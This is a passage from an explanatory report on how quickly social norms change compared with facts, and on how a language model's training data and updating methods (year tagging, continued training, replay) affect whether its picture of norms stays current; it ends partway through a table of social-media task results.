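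Some other norms about sex hardly moved in the same period. In *Sexual morality*, the data scientist Allen Downey compares answers to four questions from the same survey between 1972 and 2024. The share of Americans who consider sex before marriage always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% to about 20%. Nearly everyone disapproved of extramarital sex in the 1970s and still does. Disapproval of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16 has fallen by about 15 percentage points since 2005 but remains high. Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm may be more stable than those based on religion or convention, but the survey doesn't record people's reasons.

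The polling company Gallup has asked Americans every May since 2001 whether they consider various behaviours morally acceptable. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reviews the results up to 2025. Between 2001 and 2025, acceptance of married people having affairs and of cloning humans each rose from 7% to 8%, while acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose from 40% to 64%. Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from almost two thirds to less than half. Acceptance of gambling was 63% in both years but had reached 71% in between.

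The permissive trend has since stalled, and on some issues it has reversed. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours on its list fell by six to nine points in the year to May 2026. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, having a baby outside marriage from 67% to 58%, gambling from 63% to 57% and sex between teenagers from 41% to 35%. Acceptance of cloning animals, the fifth, fell to 27%. Most behaviours are still more widely accepted than they were 25 years ago.

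The sharp drop in acceptance of birth control comes from a single poll and could reflect an unusual sample, because views had barely changed since Gallup first asked about them in 2012 and several other measures fell in the same month. The decline on same-sex relations is better established because it has lasted for several polls. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), acceptance peaked at 71% in 2022, fell to 64% a year later and is now 62%. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and has since slipped to 65%. Downey also finds a slight rise in opposition to same-sex relations since 2020 in the General Social Survey.

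The national figures hide most of the change. Acceptance of same-sex relations fell by 21 points in four years among Republicans, to 35%, while it stayed at about 81% among Democrats. The Republican decline, at more than five points a year, was about three times as fast as the long national rise. A model that learned only the national average would capture little of it.

Reversals also make lag difficult to define. The 2026 figure of 62% is the lowest since 2016, so a model that reflects American opinion from about 2016 would now be more accurate than one that reflects opinion from 2022. Republicans' current views resemble those they held from 2005 to 2014. If a model's answers match today's level, it may be up to date, or it may be ten years behind and match by coincidence. To tell which, a researcher would also have to ask it about the rise and the fall, which is what change alignment measures.

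### Generations and changed minds

A society's average opinion can change because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with other views take their place. Replacement alone is slow, steady and fairly easy to forecast. If 2% of a country's adults are replaced each year, and those who come of age are 50 points more accepting of something than those who die, the national average rises by one point a year, assuming nobody changes their mind. Replacement alone therefore can't produce a drop of 21 points in four years.

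Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often American adults change their minds in a lasting way. They wrote down two simple models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, the answer at time t is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t),

where v(t) stands for whatever has influenced the person since the last interview. In the settled dispositions model it is

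y(t) = U + v(t),

where U is a tendency that the person acquired early in life and that stays fixed.

A man might agree in one interview that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, then disagree two years later. Under the active updating model, the disagreement is his new baseline, so his third answer should resemble his second more than his first. Under the settled dispositions model, something temporarily moved him away from his usual answer, so his third answer should resemble his first as much as his second. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two models by interviewing the same people three times.

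Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better. Most changes in people's answers were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also more common in public behaviour, such as going to church, and in beliefs about high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

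Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It combines 53 questions from the General Social Survey into one measure of how conservative a person's answers are. From 1972 to 2024 the average fell by 16.4 percentage points. Generational replacement accounts for about 11.8 of those points, or more than two thirds, and people changing their minds accounts for about 4.6.

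The fastest norms are exceptions to this. Of the four questions about sex, the one on same-sex relations showed by far the largest change within generations, on top of the change between them. Both processes are probably needed to move an opinion 1.6 points a year for thirty years. Some researchers also think that adults change more than Kiley and Vaisey found. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six panels that followed people for much longer, and points to growing evidence of change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two sides have disagreed largely because they asked whether people change rather than how much.

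When a norm shifts because younger generations replace older ones, it is easier to keep a model current, because a single survey broken down by age already indicates where opinion is heading. Shifts that come from people changing their minds are harder to predict, and they are most likely on high-profile issues, where an outdated answer would annoy the most people.

### Do arguments from harm and fairness win?

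Generational replacement explains the pace of many changes but not their direction. The *moral argument theory*, which Pontus Strimling and others tested on American opinion in 2019, is meant to predict the direction. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal only to conservatives. On each issue, the side with more arguments of the first kind should therefore gain support over time.

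Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the mathematics. Let q be the share of liberals in the population, a the size of the argument advantage (between 0 and 1), d the chance of hearing an argument in one time step and s the chance that a convincing argument changes the listener's mind. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, and m = ql + (1 − q)c its share in the whole population. In each step, the two shares change by

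- liberals: ds[a·l(1 − m) − (1 − q)(l − c)]
- conservatives: ds·q(l − c)

Suppose a population is half liberal, with opinion split evenly in both groups, an advantage of 0.5 and ds equal to 0.1. In the first step, equal numbers of liberals hear arguments for each side, but those who already hold the favoured opinion are only half as likely to switch, so its share among liberals rises from 50% to 51.25%. Conservatives always find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, so their split doesn't change in this step. In the second step, they hear the favoured opinion slightly more often because more liberals now hold it, and its share among conservatives rises to 50.06%. Conservatives therefore move in the same direction as liberals, but later and more slowly.

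To test the theory, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues. They compared the answers with changes in opinion in up to 94 societies, using the World Values Survey and similar programmes. The correlation between argument advantage and the direction and speed of change was 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had one of the largest advantages and rose fastest. The odds of acceptance multiplied by about 1.9 every ten years, which would take a country from 30% acceptance to 45%.

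The theory also has clear misses. Harm and fairness favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues point this case out and suggest that rising immigration changed people's concerns. Their fuller data contain another that they don't discuss: acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly across 35 countries, although arguments about harm count against it. The researchers also measured the arguments only after the changes had taken place. People may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a side that has been winning for thirty years, which would make the theory look better than it is. (They do cite earlier work that used the theory to predict American opinion in advance.)

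The recent American reversal is harder for the theory to explain. In the model, conservatives move towards the favoured opinion whenever liberals are ahead of them. With acceptance of same-sex relations at 81% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans, Republican acceptance should be rising, but it has dropped sharply. Party is only a rough stand-in for the theory's two moral types, and some people may have switched parties. Even so, the theory doesn't account for the campaign by conservative leaders against diversity programmes, which Gallup mentions as background to the decline. The theory might help an updater guess where a norm will be in thirty years, but it would have been a poor guide to the last four years.

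### Change with and without an authority

Language offers an unusually clean comparison between norms that an authority changes and norms that change by themselves, because some languages have an official authority and books record what people actually wrote. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, followed 2,541 conventions of spelling and word choice in about five million books published between 1800 and 2008. They fall into three groups:

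- Formal authority: 23 Spanish spellings that the Royal Spanish Academy changed by decree, such as "quando" to "cuando" in 1815.
- Informal authority: 900 American spellings that dictionaries promoted, such as "center" for "centre".
- No authority: the choice between two equivalent endings (-ra and -se) for 1,571 Spanish verbs, 46 American expressions that replaced British ones, such as "garbage" for "rubbish", and the accent on the Spanish word "sólo".

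The academy's changes show up as abrupt jumps, those promoted by dictionaries as smoother curves, and the unregulated ones as slow drifts over decades or longer. The researchers fitted one model to all three. Each year a small share c of writers stick to one form whatever happens. Of the rest, a share γ obey the authority, and the others copy whatever is common at the time. If n is the share of the new form and the stubborn writers prefer it, then

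n(t + 1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ)n(t) + (1 − c)γE + c,

where E is 1 if an authority backs the new form and ½ if it is neutral. (If the stubborn writers prefer the old form, as they did in the two regulated groups, the final c drops out.) The best fit for γ was 0.2 with the academy, 0.02 with dictionaries and practically zero for the verb endings and the American expressions.

Each year, the gap between the new form's share and its eventual level is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 − γ). The gap halves in about three years with the academy's values, about thirty with the dictionaries' values, and nearly 140 for the Spanish verb endings. In the books, the verb endings did change slowly, with -se falling from about 80% of uses to about 20% over two centuries.

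Even the fastest of these groups took several years to spread through the books, partly because publishers reprinted old texts with the old spelling. Someone who read the academy's announcement in 1815 could have updated a list of spellings that day, but someone who inferred the norm from new books, much as a language model does, would have been years behind.

The comparison probably overstates what authorities can do. On average, the new spellings already made up 42% of uses when the academy imposed them, so it was partly ratifying changes already under way. The words also weren't randomly assigned to the three groups, and few people feel strongly about a verb ending. Unregulated language can change quickly too. *A model of grassroots changes in linguistic systems* (2014) puts the fastest changes, such as new slang and jargon, at a few months or less. But if the contrast carries over to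 social norms at all, the norms that an institution issues and dates should be the fastest to change and the easiest to update.

### Types of norm by speed

Most of these comparisons leave out etiquette around new technology because there are no earlier ratings to compare with. Eriksson and colleagues added mobile phones to their global survey, but Gelfand's earlier survey hadn't asked about them. The same is true of taking selfies and working on a laptop in the American study. Headphones are a partial exception, since both global surveys covered them, and they had the second-largest change of the twelve behaviours.

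Norms for using AI are newer still. *Shaping new norms for AI* raises the question of whether readers will resent imperfect English from a writer who could have polished it with ChatGPT, or will instead distrust text that a machine has edited. People had not yet settled this when the paper appeared. A model trained before a norm forms can learn the arguments of the first year or two and repeat them after people have settled on an answer.

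Some kinds of norm have no survey series, so the table below includes guesses. Each entry is marked "data" if it is based on the evidence above and "judgement" if it is a guess.

| Type of norm | Typical speed | Direction | How easy to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prohibitions | Almost no change: acceptance of affairs went from 7% to 8% in 24 years (data) | Flat for affairs, stricter for fighting (data) | Easy, but surveys seldom ask about the most obvious ones (judgement) |
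| Everyday manners | About 0.2 points on a six-point scale in 20 years (data) | Stricter for arguing, looser for crying and eating (data) | Possible, but the surveys are decades apart (data) |
| Contested moral issues | Up to about 1.7 points a year for decades, and over 5 points a year within one party (data) | More permissive on most issues until the early 2020s, then flat or reversing in the US (data) | Good in the US, with yearly polls (data); worse in many other countries (judgement) |
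| Etiquette around new technology, including AI | Fast at first, slower once habits form (judgement) | Looser for headphones (data); unclear for AI (judgement) | Poor, because there is often no earlier survey (data) |
| Terms for groups | Months to decades (judgement) | Usually towards terms that the group prefers (judgement) | Easy to count in text, harder to tell who objects (judgement) |
| Rules changed by a sudden event | Days or weeks (judgement) | Depends on the event, and often reverses afterwards (judgement) | Good for official rules, poor for informal ones (judgement) |

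The entries on contested issues come almost entirely from the United States, which polls its citizens on morality more often than most countries do. Pollsters also tend to drop questions about an issue once it is no longer contested. According to Kiley and Vaisey, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, but three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. The latest measurement of a norm may therefore be old only because people considered the issue settled.

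### How facts compare

Norms should be compared with facts that can go out of date, many of which change faster than any norm in the long survey series. Most facts, such as who wrote *Hamlet* or the chemical formula of water, never change and so never need updating. Including them would make facts as a whole look far more stable than norms.

The earliest Claude Fable 5 could be retired is seventeen months after its training data ends. If British prime ministers kept changing at their recent pace of six times in ten years, and at random moments, the chance of at least one handover in that time would be about 57%. Acceptance of same-sex relations, at its average pace between 1990 and 2021, would change by 2.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of an ordinary poll. Acceptance of affairs would change by less than a tenth of a point.

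An error of two points would also almost never change the advice a model gives. Judging only by speed of change, most norms should therefore be less stale than facts that go out of date quickly. The exceptions are norms that change abruptly, as Republican opinion did after 2022.

This comparison assumes that the model's picture of a norm was current when its training data ended, which may not be true. If its picture of American opinion on same-sex relations in 2021 had actually come from 2010, it would have been off by 20 points before anyone used the model, and another seventeen months would have made little difference.

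## Text evidence: what training data records about norms and their dates

Whether a model's picture of a norm is current at its training cutoff depends on what people wrote about the norm, when they wrote it, and how much of that writing was in the training data. Newspapers report a change of prime minister within hours, usually with a date. A change in manners gets no comparable coverage, so a model has to learn most of what it knows about manners from text about other subjects.

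### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often people write about things with how often those things happen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". They call this mismatch *reporting bias* and explain it partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Everyone knows that people breathe, so writers rarely mention it. Writers also prefer topics that interest readers, such as murder.

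Norms are probably an extreme case, because a community's members already know its rules. Hardly anyone writes "I went to the library and didn't shout", but people do write about a man who shouted, or argue about whether the library should allow phone calls. A program that treated such text as a representative sample would overestimate how often library users shout and how much people disagree about whether they should.

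Unstated knowledge leaves traces in text, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Norms leave similar traces. In the invented country with the changing wedding etiquette, someone might write "she declined by text, but the bride didn't mind". The "but" shows that brides were expected to mind. A model trained to predict the next word can learn this expectation without reading the rule itself.

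Once the norm has gone, people write "she texted to say she couldn't come" without mentioning that texting was ever a problem or that it has stopped being one. People seldom state either the old rule or the new one while it is widely accepted, so explicit discussion should come mostly from the years of argument in between. This is an inference from reporting bias. The end of the argument may itself go unrecorded, because nobody has to write about it.

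Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that older language models partly corrected for reporting bias, judging common but unmentioned actions more plausible than phrase counts would suggest. But the models also overestimated how likely very rare actions were, even more than their training text did. A model with the same fault might overestimate how often people take offence.

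### How old the text is

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has regularly scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. A typical scan takes about two weeks, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses the archive to sample web pages. These scans supplied most of the pretraining text for the open model Olmo 3. Its developers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and kept 38.7 billion after basic filtering, according to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

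A web scan made in March 2023 records what was online that month, including a wedding guide posted in 2009 and never updated. Researchers who sort this material by time usually have to use the date of the scan. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for models that keep training on new web text, labels 114 scans from 2013 to 2024 by their month of release. The wording of a page seldom gives a better date. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) finds that, in full copies of Wikipedia from different years, fewer than 2.5% of the documents mention the year of the copy.

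Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured what this does to models. They collected each month's version of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on each version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia, because the model's knowledge most closely matches the articles as they stood then.

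The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text matched versions from before 2023. Other websites host old copies of articles, and each new scan collects them again. The software developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, yet the model was most familiar with Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

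Wikipedia may exaggerate the problem, since few other texts exist in so many versions. When the researchers used New York Times articles, which journalists write once, the models' familiarity with the text dropped at about the date when the models' web data ended. On the other hand, the test can't detect how old the oldest text is, because its earliest Wikipedia versions date from 2016. Advice about manners falls between the two cases, because nobody issues monthly versions of it but old advice stays online beside the new.

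Newer models show the same gap. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* repeats the test on Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023, and finds an effective cutoff of May 2019. For OLMo 2 7B, which has the same official cutoff, the result is September 2018. The Wikipedia versions used in the test stop in April 2023, so eight months of each gap come from the test itself. In OLMo 2's pretraining text, the most common year in phrases like "In 2010" is 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. This shows how much of the text discusses the past, but not when it was written, because people go on writing about 2008 for decades.

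Newer scans do contain something new. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three large web collections and tested it on the other years. They measured the excess loss

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess grew steadily with the distance between the two years. It was also larger for models trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than for the reverse, and every model in use has to work in that harder direction.

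Some of these differences come from changes in which websites were collected rather than in what people write. In all three collections the sharpest change came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. If wedding etiquette seemed to loosen between the 2016 and 2017 scans, the only reason might be that the later scans reached different people's websites.

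Thomas and colleagues also ran a detector for AI-written text on the two collections that extend past 2022. The estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. An AI-written wedding guide may be dated 2025 and still repeat manners from the much older text its model was trained on. Even an accurate date on a page would then be weak evidence of the norm's age.

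Facts about office-holders have a better source in news articles. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a searchable version of Common Crawl's separate news collection, which holds 1.3 billion articles, most of them collected within a month of publication. Developers who want recent facts can add more of this material. Repetition also helps. The Pile, an older training collection, included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. Developers can't repeat current norms in this way because no comparable document records them.

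### Averaging over periods

Suppose approval of some behaviour rises over five periods of equal length, and that a model's training text includes more from recent periods than from earlier ones:

| Period | Approval | Share of text | Approval × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 7.50 |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 12.00 |
| 4 | 65% | 25% | 16.25 |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | 21.00 |
| All | | 100% | 60.75 |

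If the text from each period reflects opinion at the time, and the model reproduces the average of its training text, its estimate of approval will be 60.75%, while actual approval is now 70%. Approval passed 60.75% shortly after the third period, so the estimate is nearly two periods out of date, even though more than half of the text comes from the last two periods.

An office that had a different holder in each period would not cause this problem. The latest holder's name appears in 30% of the text and the previous one's in 25%, so a model that gives the most common answer is right, even though 70% of the text names somebody else. The outdated answers are split among several names, whereas outdated opinions about the norm all pull the average in the same direction.

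This advantage disappears if one person held the office for the first four periods. That person's name then appears in 70% of the text and the new holder's in 30%, so the most common answer is wrong. Elizabeth II's seventy years as British monarch left this kind of record. Gordon and Van Durme wrote that a huge number of sentences calling George Bush president should count for less than the more recent ones about Barack Obama. Averaging is therefore a problem for some facts as well as for norms, and counting alone can't solve it.

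However, extra recent text helps much more with the office than with the norm. The new holder's name becomes the most common answer once just over half of the text comes from the fifth period. If half the text comes from the fifth period and the rest keeps its earlier proportions, the estimate for the norm rises only to 63.4%. The estimate would come within one point of 70% only if more than 92% of the text came from the fifth period.

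Reporting bias could make the lag worse. Suppose the argument over the norm has died down by the fifth period, so people write only a third as much about it as assumed in the table. The average then falls to 58.4%, just over two periods behind. This bias is unlikely to affect facts about who holds an office, because the news covers changes of office-holder.

The effect on a user depends on the question. A model that puts acceptance at 60.75% would correctly answer yes if asked whether most people accept the behaviour, but would wrongly answer no if asked whether two thirds do. The example also treats every text as one person's current opinion, which leaves out the many texts that describe how opinion has changed.

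### What people believe about change

A model might avoid the averaging problem by learning from people who describe the change. Someone who writes "this used to be rude, but nobody minds now" shows which attitude came first, which a simple count does not. But people are often wrong about how much opinion has changed.

The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana (2022) tested how well people can estimate changes in public opinion, using 51 survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans at least ten years apart. Mastroianni describes the study in *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* (Experimental History). Each of the 943 people in a nationally representative sample saw 20 of the questions and guessed how the public had answered in the earliest and latest surveys. The average guess about the change was wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. People overestimated the change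 on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on about 20% and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, when it had fallen.

Older people did no better than younger ones, even on periods they had lived through, and people's own opinions made little difference. People's errors mostly fitted a shared belief that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. In a follow-up study, people overestimated the shift towards liberal views while slightly underestimating how liberal attitudes are today, so they must have thought the past was more conservative than it was.

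Vivid events also mislead people. Mastroianni cites a study by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. People's own support didn't change, but they thought other people's support had risen. Since norms depend partly on such expectations, this mistake may have changed the norm. It would then be reasonable to date a change in expectations, but not attitudes, to the ruling.

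Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, give a more favourable account of public awareness. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data with two other American studies, covering 2,236 people in all. The correlation between the average perceived change on an issue and the actual change was 0.71 or 0.72 in each study. When individuals thought an opinion had changed, they got the direction right about 70% of the time. People mainly underestimated the fastest changes, such as support for gay marriage, and misjudged a few issues, including gun laws and climate. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that people may infer from mass shootings that support for gun laws has grown.

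The two accounts are compatible, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone believed every change was twice as large as it was. A model trained on what such people write could learn which norms had loosened and which had moved most, but still be badly wrong about how far and when they moved.

Suppose a columnist in the invented country writes in 2026 that "ten years ago nobody would have declined a wedding invitation by text, and now everybody does". Approval of doing so rose from 35% to 55% over that time. The columnist has the direction right but describes a rise of 100 points instead of 20. A model that combined many such columns with ordinary text might estimate today's approval fairly closely but past approval far too low. It would have good snapshot alignment and poor change alignment, and a test against the latest survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

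Both studies asked people for estimates and didn't examine what people publish, so applying their findings to training text is an assumption. Training text also includes polling reports with exact figures and dates, so a model may recall Gallup's 2022 figure for same-sex relations like any other fact. Most everyday manners have no such reports.

Text written at the time avoids hindsight, but it is an incomplete record of what people believed. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to a model and predict its moral judgements. The model was either a current one or Talkie, which was trained on English text from before 1930. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than today's, and Talkie weakened that belief more than the current model did. But Yakura and colleagues warn that Talkie's answers don't establish what people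 in 1930 believed. Talkie was trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, which leave out everyone who never got into print, and archives preserve only some of what was printed.

Later text also gets into collections of old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Talkie could correctly say who was American president in 1936. If later text can get past researchers who tried to exclude it, dating the views in an ordinary web collection will be even harder.

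### From the text to the model's answers

Training text shows which views a model could have learned, but not which of them the finished model will express. The averaging example assumes that a model blends everything it has read, but a model can also learn that different views go with different years, places or kinds of writing, and use clues in a question to choose among them. Two results count against the idea that models are stuck at the average date of their text. The models that best match Wikipedia from 2018 or 2019 still tend to switch from past to present tense near their real cutoff, and comparisons with surveys find that models on average match the latest wave best.

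Post-training then changes the answers again. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports how the small OLMo 2 model answered ten wordings of a question about the current year. After pretraining, its answers averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording. After the first stage of post-training, which used far less text than pretraining, it answered 2023 every time. That was also the most common year in the post-training examples.

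Luo and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1913. Ordinary post-training examples, whether written by people or current AI systems, would have introduced modern language and views, so the researchers built every answer from a historical document, using only words in that document and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A developer who wants a model to reflect present-day norms can instead use recent examples to update its answers. If raters reward replies that treat a text message as an acceptable way to decline an invitation, the model may give that advice even though most of the advice in its pretraining text is to send a letter.

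## Experiments with updating methods built for factual questions

Five methods published between 2021 and 2024 established the main approaches to updating an existing model with little compute. The methods are tagging text with its year, continuing training on new text, discarding answers that have probably expired, combining the weights of models from different years, and training a model to answer as of its latest year. None of the papers that introduced these methods tested a social norm, so how well the methods would work on norms must mostly be inferred from the data they need.

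Research has continued to focus on facts. *TIME* and *ChronoState*, two 2026 papers on how models handle time, describe most of the earlier research they review as work on dated facts and events.

### Scoring against dated records

Factual tests take their answers from dated records. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, built a test called TempLAMA from Wikidata, a public database in which many entries have start and end dates. They chose nine relations, such as a player's team or a city's head of government, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each. The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The test contains 50,310 queries covering 2010 to 2020.

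The usual score, called F1, measures the overlap between the words in an answer and the words in the record. If p is the share of the answer's words that appear in the record, and r is the share of the record's words that appear in the answer, F1 is 2pr / (p + r). Against "Andy Burnham", the answer "Burnham" scores 0.67 and "Keir Starmer" scores 0. Most papers multiply the result by 100.

Most facts don't change from one quarter to the next, so a model that fails to update can still have a high average score across all facts. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares Wikidata records from two periods and sorts the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Scores on unchanged facts measure how well a model retains earlier information, and scores on the other three groups measure how well it adapts.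 Anyone can regenerate the paper's test, DynamicTempLAMA, for a later period by downloading the latest records.

Norms are harder to sort into these groups. In the invented country, polls taken one year apart would always put the wedding norm in the unchanged group, because a two-point rise is well within their margin of error. Polls taken five years apart would show a ten-point rise and put the same norm in the updated group. A norm would count as new when pollsters first asked about it and as deleted when they stopped asking, although it existed before and after.

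The scoring also has to change when the right answer is a distribution of opinion. Suppose three models estimate approval in 2026 at 49%, 56% and 95%, and the survey figure is 55%. A test that only checks whether the estimate is above half would fail the 49% estimate and pass the 95% one. Measuring each estimate's distance from 55% would fix this, but only for years with a survey. Wikidata has an office-holder for every day of 2024, while a survey run every five years has no data between 2021 and 2026. A researcher could fill the gap by drawing a straight line between the two results, but this would be badly wrong if the norm had changed suddenly in 2025.

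### Tagging text with its year

Ordinary training mixes text from all years, so a model may read that a player is at two clubs and have no indication of which came later. Dhingra and colleagues put the year in front of each piece of text, as in "year: 2014". The model then learns

P(y | t ⊕ x; θ),

the probability of a missing word or name y given the surrounding text x with the year t joined to the front of it, where θ stands for the model's weights. At test time, the researchers put the year they want in the same place.

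They trained one model this way on news articles from 2010 to 2018 and another on the same articles without the year. On TempLAMA questions about those years, the tagged model scored 29.6 and the untagged one 28.1. On questions about 2019 and 2020, which neither model's training data covered, the tagged model scored 22.2 and the untagged one 19.8. Neither model predicted a fact that changed after its training, so the tagged model's advantage on those two years came from facts that had stayed the same. The untagged model's errors were often famous names from the wrong year. It gave Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, where the tagged model gave David Cameron.

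Tagging also reduced the training needed for updates. The researchers continued training the tagged model on an equal mix of 2019 and older articles. After 10,000 steps, it matched a tagged model trained from scratch for 300,000 steps and had lost little knowledge of earlier years.

In theory, this method suits norms well. When approval rises from 40% to 70% over five periods, a model that averages all its text gives about 61%, as calculated earlier. A model given the period of each text could learn five separate figures and give 70% for the latest.

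But the tag has to match the time of the opinion, and Dhingra and colleagues point out that even a news article's publication date may not match the events it describes. Only 2.1% of sentences in their articles mentioned the year of publication. For the rest, the tag was an approximation, though apparently a useful one. It would be less accurate for a wedding guide copied from a 1995 book and posted in 2025. Dating the training text may also help less with norms than with facts. Separate models for each year beat the untagged model on answers that lasted less than five years but did worse on answers that lasted longer, and most norms in the survey record change slowly.

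*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate expert on text from each period and blocks any expert trained on text from after the question's date, so that later knowledge does not affect the answer. It also proposes comparing the experts to trace how language and facts change between periods. Comparing their answers to questions about wedding invitations could directly test whether models learn a period's norms from its text.

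### Continued training on newer text

Another method needs no tags, questions or lists of changes. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a model new articles in chronological order and adjusted its weights slightly after each batch. In outline, each update is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L,

where L is the model's error in predicting the new text, ∇L is the direction in which a change of weights would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

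The researchers trained the model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a model whose training text included those two years. On one news collection, the outdated model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.45, against 21.11 for the current one. Continued training lowered it to 22.17, closing about a fifth of the gap. The effect was much larger for 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", where perplexity fell from 110 to 66. On abstracts of scientific papers, the updated model outperformed the current one. However, updating also erased some of the model's earlier knowledge about the past. A model 60% larger went out of date just as fast.

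People keep writing about behaviour, so this method has new text about norms to learn from. The results also hint at how fast such text ages. Predictions about politics and sport deteriorated faster than those about lifestyle, the topic closest to manners. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the outdated model predicted "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter" poorly, which they connect with changes in public perception. The measurement shows only that the model predicted those words poorly. It could have learned to predict them without learning anything about what people now consider acceptable.

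The largest recent test of the approach is *TiC-LM*, with over 150 experiments on 114 monthly scans of the web. To limit forgetting, the researchers used replay, which mixes old text into each update. In one version, half of each month's training text came from the current month and the rest was spread evenly over all earlier months. With a suitable training schedule, models updated with replay performed nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation.

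The best amount of old text to replay during an update depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a mature programming library, but hurt with PyTorch, which changes quickly. When the researchers gave every month an equal share, less than 1% of the last update came from the newest month, and the resulting models were much worse at predicting current text. Too much old text also leaves old norms in place. To choose the right mixture for a norm, a developer would have to know how fast it is changing, and one training run has to serve thousands of norms.

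*TiC-LM* has no test that would show whether a norm had been updated. To isolate changed facts in Wikipedia, for example, it counts prediction errors only on proper nouns, so it would not score a sentence like "Most guests now decline by text," which has no proper nouns.

### Hate speech and other social media tasks

Whether newer text helps with practical judgements is a separate question from whether it helps with predicting words. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested it on five tasks with posts from Twitter. They trained ten small models on older posts and tested them on newer ones. Then they repeated this with training sets of the same size that included other posts from the test period. The difference between the two results is the loss due to time:

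| Task | Older training posts | Test posts | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | September 2013 to March 3, 2015 | March 4–14, 2015 | 4.5 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
| Identifying the topic | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
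| Judging whether a post is positive or negative | February 2014 to December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 |

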